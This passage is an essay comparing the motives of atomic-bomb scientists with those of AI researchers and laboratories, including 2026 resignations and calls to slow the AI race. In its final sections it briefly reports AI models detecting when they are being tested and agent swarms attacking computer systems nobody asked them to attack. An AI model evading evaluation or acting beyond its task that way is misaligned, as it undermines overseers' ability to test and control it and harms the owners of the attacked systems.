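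If Bernstein and Sherwin are right, it is not surprising that work on the bomb continued without a pause when Germany surrendered in May 1945. The surrender was a turning point for the physicists who had joined because of Hitler, but not for the people giving them orders. This also helps explain why even the Chicago scientists, who had time to think, mostly argued about how the bomb should be used. But it explains government policy, and a physicist could know what the government intended and still decide to leave, as Rotblat did.

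### Authority at Los Alamos

Thorpe looks at the laboratory itself and argues that large, specialised, bureaucratic institutions give their members a "limited and fragmented" sense of responsibility. Each person feels responsible for their own task and leaves the purpose of the work to others.

Division of labour is a better explanation for the uranium and plutonium plants than for Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer let scientists hear about the whole problem. Knowing the purpose did not make people hesitate. The young soldiers at the calculating machines worked harder after Feynman told them what their numbers were for. But Los Alamos did divide authority. Oppenheimer advised the government on using the bomb but, by Teller's account, discouraged Teller from trying to influence the decision. Most of the staff seem to have accepted that someone they admired was handling it.

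Thorpe also examines charisma, and how other people's expectations shaped Oppenheimer as much as he shaped them. Ray Monk's biography, which Lears reviewed in the London Review of Books, offers a more personal explanation. In Monk's account, Oppenheimer always longed to be at the centre of every important scientific and political discussion, and had "an unerring sense of what Groves wished to hear". This is ambition rather than fascination, and it would have kept him at his post whatever the state of the design. It does little to explain why the hundreds of people who worked for him, and had no hope of reaching the centre, kept working.

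### Technological momentum

Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, gave the best-known definition of momentum. In his account, people can shape a technical system fairly freely while it is young. As it grows, it comes to include factories, trained staff, budgets and organisations whose future depends on it, and it becomes much harder to stop or redirect.

His early example was the German chemical industry. Engineers at BASF had learned to make ammonia at very high pressure. After the First World War they looked for other uses for their skills and equipment, and made methanol and then petrol from coal. By 1933 BASF, now part of the giant firm IG Farben, had so much invested in synthetic petrol that it welcomed a contract with Hitler's government. This could happen without the engineers being Nazis, because they had a technique and wanted to use it.

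Hughes later wrote about the Manhattan Project as a system of this kind, and its size makes the comparison easy. By 1945, stopping would have meant telling Congress that two billion dollars had produced nothing. But anyone can say afterward that a project that continued had momentum, so the idea is more useful in cases where it could have been wrong. Momentum explains why Los Alamos went ahead with the Greenhouse fusion experiment in 1951, but not why the laboratory dropped the plutonium gun in 1944. It may have dropped the gun because there was a war on and it had another way to reach the same goal.

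Hughes's account also allows for fascination, since skilled people who enjoy using their skills help keep a system going. His German engineers resemble Taylor, who kept seeing how far he could push known bomb designs.

### Hurry and the Good Samaritan

The psychologists' experiments deal with much smaller decisions. None included weapons scientists or varied how interesting a task was, so they cannot directly measure the effect of fascination. They can show whether other factors are enough to make ordinary people miss or set aside a moral question.

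Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, tested how hurry affected students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk in one building and then walked to another to record it. Half were assigned the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help a man beaten by robbers, and the rest were assigned jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students that they were late, some to go straight over, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. Along the route, a shabbily dressed man working for the experimenters sat slumped in a doorway, and he coughed twice and groaned as each student passed.

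Of the 40 students in the analysis, 16 offered some kind of help. The share was 63 per cent among those with time to spare, 45 per cent in the middle group and 10 per cent (one student out of ten) among those who were late. Some students on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man. Among those assigned the parable, 53 per cent helped, against 29 per cent of the others. That difference was not statistically significant, but with so few people, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

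The interviews afterwards are more relevant to Los Alamos than the percentages. Almost all the hurried students remembered the man and agreed, on reflection, that he might have needed help. But some had not seen the scene as "an occasion for an ethical decision" while they were walking past. Others arrived anxious and upset. Darley and Batson thought these students were torn between the man and the experimenter, who was depending on them to arrive on time.

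Feynman's claim that it never occurred to him to reconsider sounds like the first group, and Hans Bethe's wartime explanation, that he had a hard job to do and wanted to get it done, is similar. However, the physicists were busy for two years and had dinner together every night, so they had more chances to notice a moral question than students crossing an alley a few minutes late. Wilson also called his meeting despite the hurry.

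Later researchers have tested related ideas more often than the hurry effect itself. *Who helps the samaritan?* describes an experiment that gave Christian undergraduates benevolent verses, credited either to the Bible or to American statesmen, and then a chance to pick up envelopes someone had dropped. The experiment varied the message but not how hurried the students were. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure* covers a much larger test, in which 21 laboratories in 12 countries had 3,596 people play an economic game. Time pressure had no overall effect on how much they cooperated. Choosing quickly in a game is different from rushing past a sick man, but the result is a reason not to assume that pressure always makes people less generous.

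### Investing more in a failing project

Barry Staw, who studied behaviour in organisations, asked why people keep putting resources into something that is going badly. For his 1976 paper, "Knee-deep in the big muddy", he had 240 business students play the financial executive of a company with falling profits. Some chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research. They then read that the chosen division had done well or badly over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. The other students made only the second decision, after reading that somebody else had made the first.

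Students who had picked a failing division themselves gave it about $13 million of the $20 million. In the other three groups, the division funded first got about $8 million to $9.5 million. Staw concluded that the students in the first group were trying to justify their original choice.

This result has not held up well. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, repeated the condition in which participants made the first choice themselves and it turned out badly, and found no escalation. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, ran the whole task with 365 Polish speakers. Their participants gave more money to whichever division was doing better, regardless of who had made the first choice.

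The Polish team left out part of Staw's procedure. Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), which gives the same task to a language model, mentions that he also had participants write their names on every page. Putting a reason and a name on paper may be what commits people. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists another attempt from 2022 as mixed, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support. The effect probably exists under some conditions, but the evidence is too mixed to rely on heavily.

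Staw's result would not explain Trinity even if it were reliable, because his students were backing a failing project, while implosion was starting to succeed when Germany surrendered. Trinity better fits another idea from the same literature, that people find it harder to abandon a project they believe is nearly complete. Staw's result more closely matches Teller's attempts to rescue the classical Super in the winter of 1950–51. Rotblat's case is hard to reconcile with the theory, because his strong sense of personal responsibility should have kept him on the project, but he was the one who left.

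### Business decisions and ethical decisions

In *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (1999), Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick reported three studies of what kind of decision people think they are making in dilemmas where everyone gains if everyone cooperates. One scenario concerned limits on an industry's toxic gases. People cooperated less with a weak system of inspections and penalties than with none. The penalties seem to have led them to see the choice as a business decision, in which they could weigh the fine against the profit, rather than an ethical one.

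When participants could say what sort of decision they faced, 96 per cent chose "business" or "ethical" from a list that also included legal, environmental and personal. According to Tenbrunsel's figures, quoted in The Dish's *Ethics In Business* (2011), more than 94 per cent of those who saw an ethical decision then behaved ethically, against about 44 per cent of those who saw a business decision. She compared this with the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. Engineers had recommended postponing, but the contractor's managers were asked to make a "management decision" and approved the launch.

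*Ethical Fading* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 2004) describes how people deceive themselves until they no longer see the moral side of a choice. Euphemisms make this easier, and so does moving by small steps, each only slightly worse than the last.

People who already meant to behave badly may have preferred to call the decision a business matter, so the gap between 94 and 44 per cent does not prove that the framing caused the behaviour. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann (2021), in *It's Just Business*, concede that most earlier work had only measured how people saw a decision, which is weak evidence of cause. In their own experiments they assigned the frame, and people given the business frame misrepresented information more often.

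All these experiments compared business with ethics. A technical frame may have the same effect, but that is only a plausible guess. Rees and colleagues mention the head of Volkswagen, who described his company's cheating on emissions tests as a technical problem and said he could not understand why anyone called it an ethical one. Oppenheimer seems to have done something similar when he put the technical question first and the humane question later. But his committee raised moral objections in 1949, so a technical setting does not always keep people from seeing the ethical question.

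### Bandura's moral disengagement

Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, tried to explain why decent people sometimes do terrible things without feeling that they have changed. In his theory, people normally behave well because they expect to condemn themselves if they don't. But this restraint has to be activated, and people can prevent that. He called this moral disengagement and listed eight ways people do it.

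A person can give the act a worthy purpose, call it by a harmless name, or compare it with something worse. He can say that his superiors are responsible, or that so many people took part that nobody is. He can ignore or play down the harm. He can also think of the victims as less than human, or blame them for the harm.

Several of these appear among the bomb designers. Taylor told his mother that he was one of the world's peacemakers. Teller felt relieved when Oppenheimer assured him that wise men in Washington would decide. Fascination could make some of the items on Bandura's list easier, though he does not include it, because a person absorbed in studying shock waves is not thinking about the city a bomb would destroy.

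In a 1975 experiment, Bandura and two colleagues had students punish other people's mistakes with what they believed were electric shocks. The students chose stronger shocks when they shared responsibility with others, and when they had overheard someone describe the recipients as animals. These results support two of the theory's eight mechanisms. The theory is harder to apply to Los Alamos because it can't separate an excuse from a good reason. A physicist who said in July 1945 that the bomb would end the war and save lives was giving the work a worthy purpose, and he may also have been right. To call that disengagement, one has to show that he would have reached a different conclusion if he had thought about it honestly.

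### What each explanation predicts

The table applies each explanation to three moments in a weapons project. Its predictions are inferences from the arguments above; the historians and psychologists did not make them. Most of the explanations predict that work would continue after the enemy disappeared, so Germany's surrender does little to distinguish between them. They differ more in the other two columns, which cover a design that starts to work and finished work.

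| Explanation | The enemy disappears | The design starts to work | The work is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fascination | Work continues while the problem is interesting | Enthusiasm rises and objections fade | Doubts return, or people look for a new problem |
| Fear of an enemy | Work slows or stops | Little change, unless the enemy could find the same design | Relief, then less interest in further weapons |
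| Assumption of use | Work continues against another target | Officials plan for use | The weapon goes into use without a new debate |
| Authority in the laboratory | Work continues until the leaders say otherwise | Scientists leave its use to their superiors | Doubts surface when the leaders loosen their hold |
| Technological momentum | Work continues for a new reason | Money and staff increase | The organisation looks for another project |
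| Hurry | No change while the deadline stands | Fewer doubts if a test date is close | Doubts return quickly |
| Escalating commitment | Those who started the project defend it hardest | Less need to defend the original choice | The effect ends |
| Business or technical framing | No change unless someone raises the moral question | No change | No change unless someone raises the moral question |
| Moral disengagement | A new justification replaces the old one | More effort to play down the harm | The justifications continue |

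## AI researchers who apply Oppenheimer's phrase to themselves

At a conference at the Royal Society in London in 2015, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that political systems would use artificial intelligence "to terrorize people". When Bostrom asked why he worked on it, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

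*The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), the New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, says that Hinton smiled awkwardly as he spoke. The reporter, not Hinton, made the connection on this occasion, hearing an echo of Oppenheimer's sentence in the word "sweet".

Unlike most of the bomb scientists who spoke of fascination, Hinton was still doing the research when he made his remark, and he did not publicly express regret for it until eight years later. His remark is therefore closer to Teller's letter of July 1945 than to Taylor's memoir. He also could have given more respectable reasons but did not. However, it was a single remark, made in a crowd at the end of a conference. He did not expect machines to match human intelligence before 2070, and the distance of most of the danger may have made his fascination easier to admit.

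Hinton had evidently thought about the danger, though. He believed agencies such as the National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology. When the reporter asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton compared it to a child controlling its parents, and said less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. Unlike Feynman, who said the question of whether to go on had never occurred to him, Hinton continued his work after considering it and reaching a gloomy answer.

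### The line Hinton stopped using

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. Metz (2023) reports in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* that when people asked Hinton how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase the shortened form of Oppenheimer's sentence, but that he no longer did so.

Other articles have retold the story, including *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* (AI Business, that same week) and *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026). These retellings probably come from Metz, so they add little to the evidence that Hinton had this habit. The New Yorker's account adds more, because a different reporter heard him say something similar eight years earlier.

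Hinton changed his mind because the technology improved. He had thought that neural networks, which learn skills by analysing data, handled language worse than people do. In 2022, as Google and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, built much larger ones, he began to think that what went on inside them might be "a lot better than what is going on in the brain".

He therefore began to argue about AI in public after it had succeeded, which is the order Oppenheimer described. But someone who simply followed the evidence would also have become alarmed then, because a system that barely works can't take control of anything.

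Hinton's early career is better evidence of fascination. He took up neural networks in 1972, as a graduate student in Edinburgh, when few researchers believed in them. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, remembers him as an obscure scientist and an "ebullient advocate" of an approach outside the mainstream. He could expect little money or fame from an unpopular idea, and he had no enemy to beat, unlike the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project in fear of Hitler. Interest in the problem is therefore a much more convincing explanation for his choice than for theirs. But Wright doubts that even Hinton saw in 1983 how powerful the approach would become, so Hinton probably had no serious moral doubts to overcome when he chose it.

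Hinton did act on one moral objection in the 1980s, when he left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada because he was reluctant to take money from the Pentagon, which paid for most American AI research. He strongly opposes what he calls "robot soldiers". Moving to Canada let him continue his research without compromising his principles, an option nobody at Los Alamos had.

### Curiosity and stock options

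Hinton no longer quotes Oppenheimer, but he still explains researchers' motives in much the same way. He told Fortune that researchers work on problems that make them curious and do not start by asking about the future of humanity. They have "little goals", such as getting a computer to recognise things in images or generate convincing videos. He said the companies' owners want short-term profits. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports these remarks, which Fortune first published in August 2025.

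These small goals resemble Ted Taylor's list of possible improvements to fission bombs. With such goals, even researchers who have no great passion for the work can easily avoid the moral question. Someone trying to make a program label photographs correctly has no particular reason to think about human extinction while doing so.

At a conference in New York in May 2026, Hinton talked more about money and rivalry. He said that if he had stock options and wanted to reach a trillion dollars quickly, he would "just build a huge computer and get on with it". If he cared about the future of humanity, he might try many different approaches in the hope of developing "better beings". He blamed the race between companies to build the smartest AI. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also reports that when someone asked how he compared with Oppenheimer,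 he answered, "Oppenheimer never got the Nobel Prize in physics", which Hinton had won in 2024.

His division between curious researchers and profit-seeking owners is too neat, because researchers can own shares and owners can be curious. Google paid $44 million for a company he had started with two of his students, and he then worked at Google for a decade.

In 2023 Hinton told Metz that a part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. Alpañés reported in October 2026 that Hinton still regretted it to some extent. The next month he said it might be that people would have been better off never developing AI (quoted in TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’*). He also warned that AI could cause a large-scale incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout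 of power or financial systems (Booth 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*).

His estimates of the worst outcome vary widely. Lichtenberg reported in June 2026 that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. In October Alpañés quoted him as putting the chance that it "will destroy us" at 1 per cent. He may have changed his mind or been answering a different question, but the difference matters for judging his motives, because a person who expects great benefits from AI could more easily justify working on it at a risk of 1 per cent than at 20.

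### Bengio's essay of 2023

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton. Of the field's founders, he has given the most detailed account of how he avoided thinking about the danger. His August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* begins by correcting a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work. He had never said so, but had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers and identities around doing something useful.

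For most of his career, which began in 1986, Bengio wanted to know whether intelligence, like physics, could be explained by a few simple principles. He called this "a pure pursuit of knowledge, beautiful, but mostly detached from society". It did not occur to him that some knowledge might be dangerous.

In about 2019, Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that people could lose control of AI systems more intelligent than themselves. Bengio understood the argument but did not take in what it meant for his own career. He went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way".

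He had reasons for this, which he says many of his colleagues still gave in 2023. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel like much of a threat. He expected society to enjoy large benefits long before any catastrophe, and he thought nobody could design safety measures for machines that did not yet exist.

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. For more than two years he had also been working on a way to give neural networks deliberate reasoning, the main ability he thought they lacked. Considering both ChatGPT's performance and his own research, he cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between five and twenty years, with 90 per cent confidence.

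In the essay, Bengio puts most of the blame on self-image. He writes that people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, so they dismiss the thought that they may have contributed to something terrible, or look for a reassuring argument. This is close to what Bandura called moral disengagement. Protecting one's self-image differs from fascination, because a person could do it while working on something that bored him. Bengio mentions beauty only when he describes the years before he saw any danger.

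He also says that biases probably still affect his own thinking, and he asks people on both sides of the debate to examine theirs. This is fair, because anyone who has just changed his mind may find it comforting to think that his old colleagues are deceiving themselves.

### "The work I loved"

In October 2026, Bengio gave more weight to enjoyment than he had three years earlier. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers he had trained or who had built on his work, he wrote that he had fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning" and believed what he needed to believe "so that I could keep doing the work I loved" (Bengio, 2026). He also repeated that he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm.

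Taylor described something very similar when he called himself highly skilled at rationalising what he wanted to do. Both men say that they accepted a weak argument for continuing the work because they loved it, and neither says that he saw the danger clearly and found the work irresistible.

The letter is also a recruitment appeal, which gave Bengio a reason to dwell on the love of research he shared with his readers. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build trustworthy AI. It has received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Bengio tells his readers that LawZero needs people like them, but he had made essentially the same confession in 2023, before he had LawZero to recruit for.

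Money does not explain Bengio's conduct well. TIME's 2023 profile *Yoshua Bengio* says that industry's higher salaries and larger computers never enticed him. His motives seem instead to have been curiosity, reputation and a belief that the work would do good.

Fascination did not keep Bengio from changing course. He told TIME that the experience was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". His research on reasoning was promising in the winter of 2022–23, which was part of what frightened him. Taylor, by contrast, turned against nuclear weapons after he had stopped designing them. But Bengio had an advantage over a bomb designer with doubts, because he could move to technical research on AI safety and still have hard problems to work on.

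### Altman's use of Oppenheimer

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also paraphrased Oppenheimer, but to make a different point. At a dinner in San Francisco in the summer of 2019, he told Cade Metz, "Technology happens because it is possible." He compared OpenAI's ambition with the Manhattan Project's, and mentioned that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday. Metz published the conversation in a New York Times profile that the NZ Herald (2023) reprinted.

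This remark is about inevitability, and it closely resembles Oppenheimer's statement to his colleagues in November 1945 that a scientist "cannot stop such a thing". It does not mention the pleasure of the work. Altman would be a poor source on that anyway, since Metz describes him as neither an engineer nor an AI researcher, but the person who sets the agenda, puts the teams together and makes the deals.

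Altman raised the moral question before the technology worked. At the same dinner, more than three years before ChatGPT, he worried that AI might spread disinformation, take people's jobs or even destroy the world. "Am I doing something good?" he asked. "Or really bad?" In 2023 he told Metz that he expected AI to solve pressing problems and raise living standards, and that it would come one way or another.

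Another profile, *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, reports that Altman had no regrets about releasing ChatGPT. He thought the early release was a public service because OpenAI could have worked in private for five more years and then shocked an unprepared public. This is an argument about how to introduce a dangerous technology, and it assumes that somebody will build it.

### Researchers who think the danger is overstated

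Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, disagrees with them. He was Meta's chief AI scientist before he left to form his own company. According to Wright, LeCun has argued that researchers understand their models well enough that humanity need not worry about large, dark surprises. If LeCun believes this, he has little moral hesitation that his fascination with the work could suppress, however much he enjoys it.

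Wright thinks LeCun is mistaken. He points out that language models learned to write computer code and to work out what people are thinking before anyone had set out to teach them either skill. This is a good objection to LeCun's judgement, but it doesn't bear on his motives, since he could be wrong about the risk without having deceived himself.

Others used to think the danger was too distant to discuss. In 2015 Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told The New Yorker that AI was "eons away". The researcher Oren Etzioni had once looked into the philosophical questions and decided they were too remote to think about productively. He said nobody responsible would expect anything remotely like AI within five to ten years, though he admitted he might be wrong and asked to see the evidence.

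That forecast now looks wrong. On the morning of Hinton's talk in May 2026, an AI had settled a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But in 2015 Hinton also thought human-level AI was decades away, and so did Bengio until ChatGPT came out. Anyone who believed this had a reason to continue the research, whether or not they found it exciting. Bengio later decided that he had believed it partly because it was convenient, but we can't assume the same of everyone else.

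Hinton says that AI researchers are making new beings. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, replied that they are making "interactive fiction", trained to predict the language of actual beings. If Marcus is right, the researchers can hardly be knowingly creating a rival species, although AI could still do harm in other ways.

### Working for the benefits

Demis Hassabis, the chief founder of the AI company DeepMind, spoke at the same Royal Society conference as Hinton and described a two-step plan to "solve intelligence" and then "use it to solve everything else". He wanted to build artificial scientists to help with climate change, disease and poverty, problems he thought might be too complex for even the smartest people to handle alone.

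When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google, they made it a condition that nobody could use its technology for espionage or defence, and that an ethics board would oversee the research as it came closer to succeeding. They raised the question of how the work should be used before the technical success, whereas Oppenheimer had described scientists arguing about it only afterwards.

People can also use the hope of doing good as an excuse. Taylor thought his bombs would abolish war, and Bengio writes that he concentrated on the good AI could do while ignoring the risks. But the expected benefits of AI are much broader than those of a hydrogen bomb, and people who worry about the risks also expect those benefits. Bostrom, who had written a book about the danger, told the conference it would be "tragic if machine intelligence were never developed to its full capacity".

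### "Somebody else would have"

Hinton said that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't, and he called this an excuse. It addresses how much difference he made but doesn't explain why he did the work. It is also more convincing for his later work than for his early work. If he and two students had not built a network in 2012 that could identify common objects in photographs, another group might well have done so soon afterwards. But hardly anyone believed in neural networks in 1972, so a replacement for him would have been much harder to find then.

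Some researchers make a stronger version of the argument. According to Metz's profile of Altman, many people inside the leading laboratories think AI could destroy humanity, and believe they are best placed to build it because they understand the danger better than anyone else. This resembles the case for making the atomic bomb before Hitler could, and it would be a reason to work on AI even if the work were tedious.

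In his letter, Bengio rejects the argument because he thinks no country or company is ready to build such systems safely. Still, he accepts that there are real reasons to stay at the companies, especially access to information and resources that outsiders do not have. He also quotes Jacob Coxon, who left the AI company Anthropic in 2026, on the momentum of the race. Coxon described his colleagues' attitude, not his own, as "almost resignation". They had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was to make their own work as safe as possible.

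### What critics say about them

Journalists have compared both Hinton and Altman with Oppenheimer. Weil (2023), in *The Oppenheimer of Our Age*, wrote that Altman hastens the progress of AI even as he insists it could destroy civilisation. Confino (2024), in *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*, grouped Hinton with Oppenheimer, Einstein and Alfred Nobel as men caught between the desire to achieve and the impulse to reflect on the consequences. What Hinton and Altman say does conflict with what they have done, but neither comparison shows why.

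Paul Graham, who worked alongside Altman for a decade, is better placed to know his motives. Metz had learned that Altman held no stake in OpenAI and took a salary of about $65,000. Graham explained Altman's choice by saying that many people work on things that won't make them richer once they have enough money, and that Altman "likes power". Neither explanation involves fascination with a technical problem.

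Some critics say the researchers worry about the wrong things. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* quotes a writer named Reisner, who heard Bengio warn that AIs might one day deceive their creators or help someone sway public opinion. Reisner objected that Bengio did not mention the fake videos already affecting public debate or seriously address the harm chatbots do to some people's mental health. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a related criticism in a speech called "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?" These critics may be right about priorities, but a researcher can care too little about present harms without being fascinated by his work.

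### What continuing to work can prove

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and keeps working on it anyway. He may love the problem. He may think the benefits in the other 90 per cent of cases are worth the risk, or that he can lower it to 9 per cent by staying. He may believe the risk would be the same if he left, or he may need the salary. He would behave the same way in every case, so we can't infer his reason from his behaviour.

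A survey question about only how dangerous AI was would have the same problem. His answer could show that he was aware of the danger, but not why he continued. The surveys that The New Yorker described in 2015, and called unscientific, were even less relevant to motive because they were about timing. One, at a conference in Puerto Rico, was about how long it would be before an AI could reason indistinguishably from a human being. In another, by Bostrom, the median answer gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050.

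A useful survey would ask about risk and motive separately. It could ask researchers who see the same level of danger whether they would stay if their work became routine but kept the same pay and the same benefits to society. Following people whose work did become routine would be better, since most of us are bad at predicting what we would give up. Bostrom came closer to the right question than a survey about risk could, because he asked Hinton why he was doing the research after Hinton had said what harm he expected.

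## Competition and calls to slow down at AI companies, compared with the bomb projects

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had 169 million views within five days, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*.

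Several people who still worked at the two companies publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people would want, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic had no plan that was "clearly on track". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) shortens this to having no plan yet, which is slightly stronger than what Hubinger wrote. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

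Feynman, Wilson and Taylor did not explain why they had kept working on weapons until long after they had left. The people at the AI companies are giving their reasons while they do the work, and they mostly cite rivalry or fear of another country, not fascination.

### Why Coxon left

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. This is capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, as distinct from safety research.

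He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He did not accuse his colleagues of being too absorbed to think.

He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about both OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. If people at Anthropic cited OpenAI and China interchangeably as reasons to hurry, commercial rivalry is hard to separate from fear of an enemy. His other reason was that the models were becoming harder to monitor and could detect when researchers were testing them.

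He left Anthropic even though his first shares there would have vested two months later. He still held shares in OpenAI, and he had not been at Anthropic long enough to have much to lose. Coxon put his time there at four months, and paddo cites a report that he joined only in July.

Other people have left with less attention. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and now works at Anthropic, another AI company. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's work on safeguards, resigned in February 2026. According to NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026), many commentators took this as a protest against compromises on safety. Sharma's letter was vaguer, and warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises" as well as AI.

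### The employees' statement of July 2026

Six weeks before Coxon left, employees of competing companies had described the same obstacle in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 of them signed. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that the world might need to "buy time", but that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

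ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstates the signers' request. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Whoever drafted the statement needed signatures from rival firms, so was unlikely to mention greed or the pleasure of research. The personal comments are less guarded but mostly give the same explanation. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the moment when AI begins to create better AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that no actor was willing to stop alone.

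The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan. They held positions like Oppenheimer's, but Oppenheimer had talked Teller out of circulating Szilard's petition in 1945. The 2026 statement did not commit its signers to do anything at their own companies.

### Pachocki on remaining at the frontier

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes a night in mid-2023 when his team at OpenAI got its first convincing results from "reasoning models", which write out their thinking before they answer. He and a colleague stayed at the office all night. By his account, they were trying to take in that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves, and wondering how to alert people, rather than thinking about the test scores or future products.

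Weisskopf remembered feeling elated at Trinity and worrying later. Pachocki remembers feeling mostly worry on the night itself, though he wrote this three years later in an essay meant as a warning. He carried on despite the worry, and OpenAI built the models. In September 2026 he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

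He gives two main reasons for continuing. OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successors, because he believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI, such as agents that break into computer systems. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

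Pachocki's first reason sounds like rivalry, but it may include some fascination, since a researcher at the frontier also gets the most interesting problems. He says he wanted to be there to influence how AI affects the world.

One of OpenAI's choices counts against fascination as its motive. Pachocki thinks the company could make its models better at mathematical research by concentrating on it, but says self-improvement and automated alignment research are more urgent. Researchers following their curiosity might well have chosen the mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, blames competitive pressure for the choice and would prefer AI that was better at mathematics or medicine and worse at improving itself.

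OpenAI was not slowing down that summer. According to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), it published Pachocki's warning on the same day as a report that its AI agents did 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human. Fortune (2026) adds that experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August. *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, objects that Pachocki wants OpenAI to be fastest and everyone to slow down, and that only the first can happen. This objection is too strong, because Pachocki also says that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, though so far OpenAI's effort to be fastest is easier to see than any slowdown.

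### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei (2026) went further than the July statement, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, though without stopping. His reasons were that AI was starting to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

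He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

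The obstacles he sees are commercial competition, authoritarian governments, and the law, since some agreements between competitors would need government support. He also thinks delay has a downside. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he hopes AI will make most major diseases curable within a decade.

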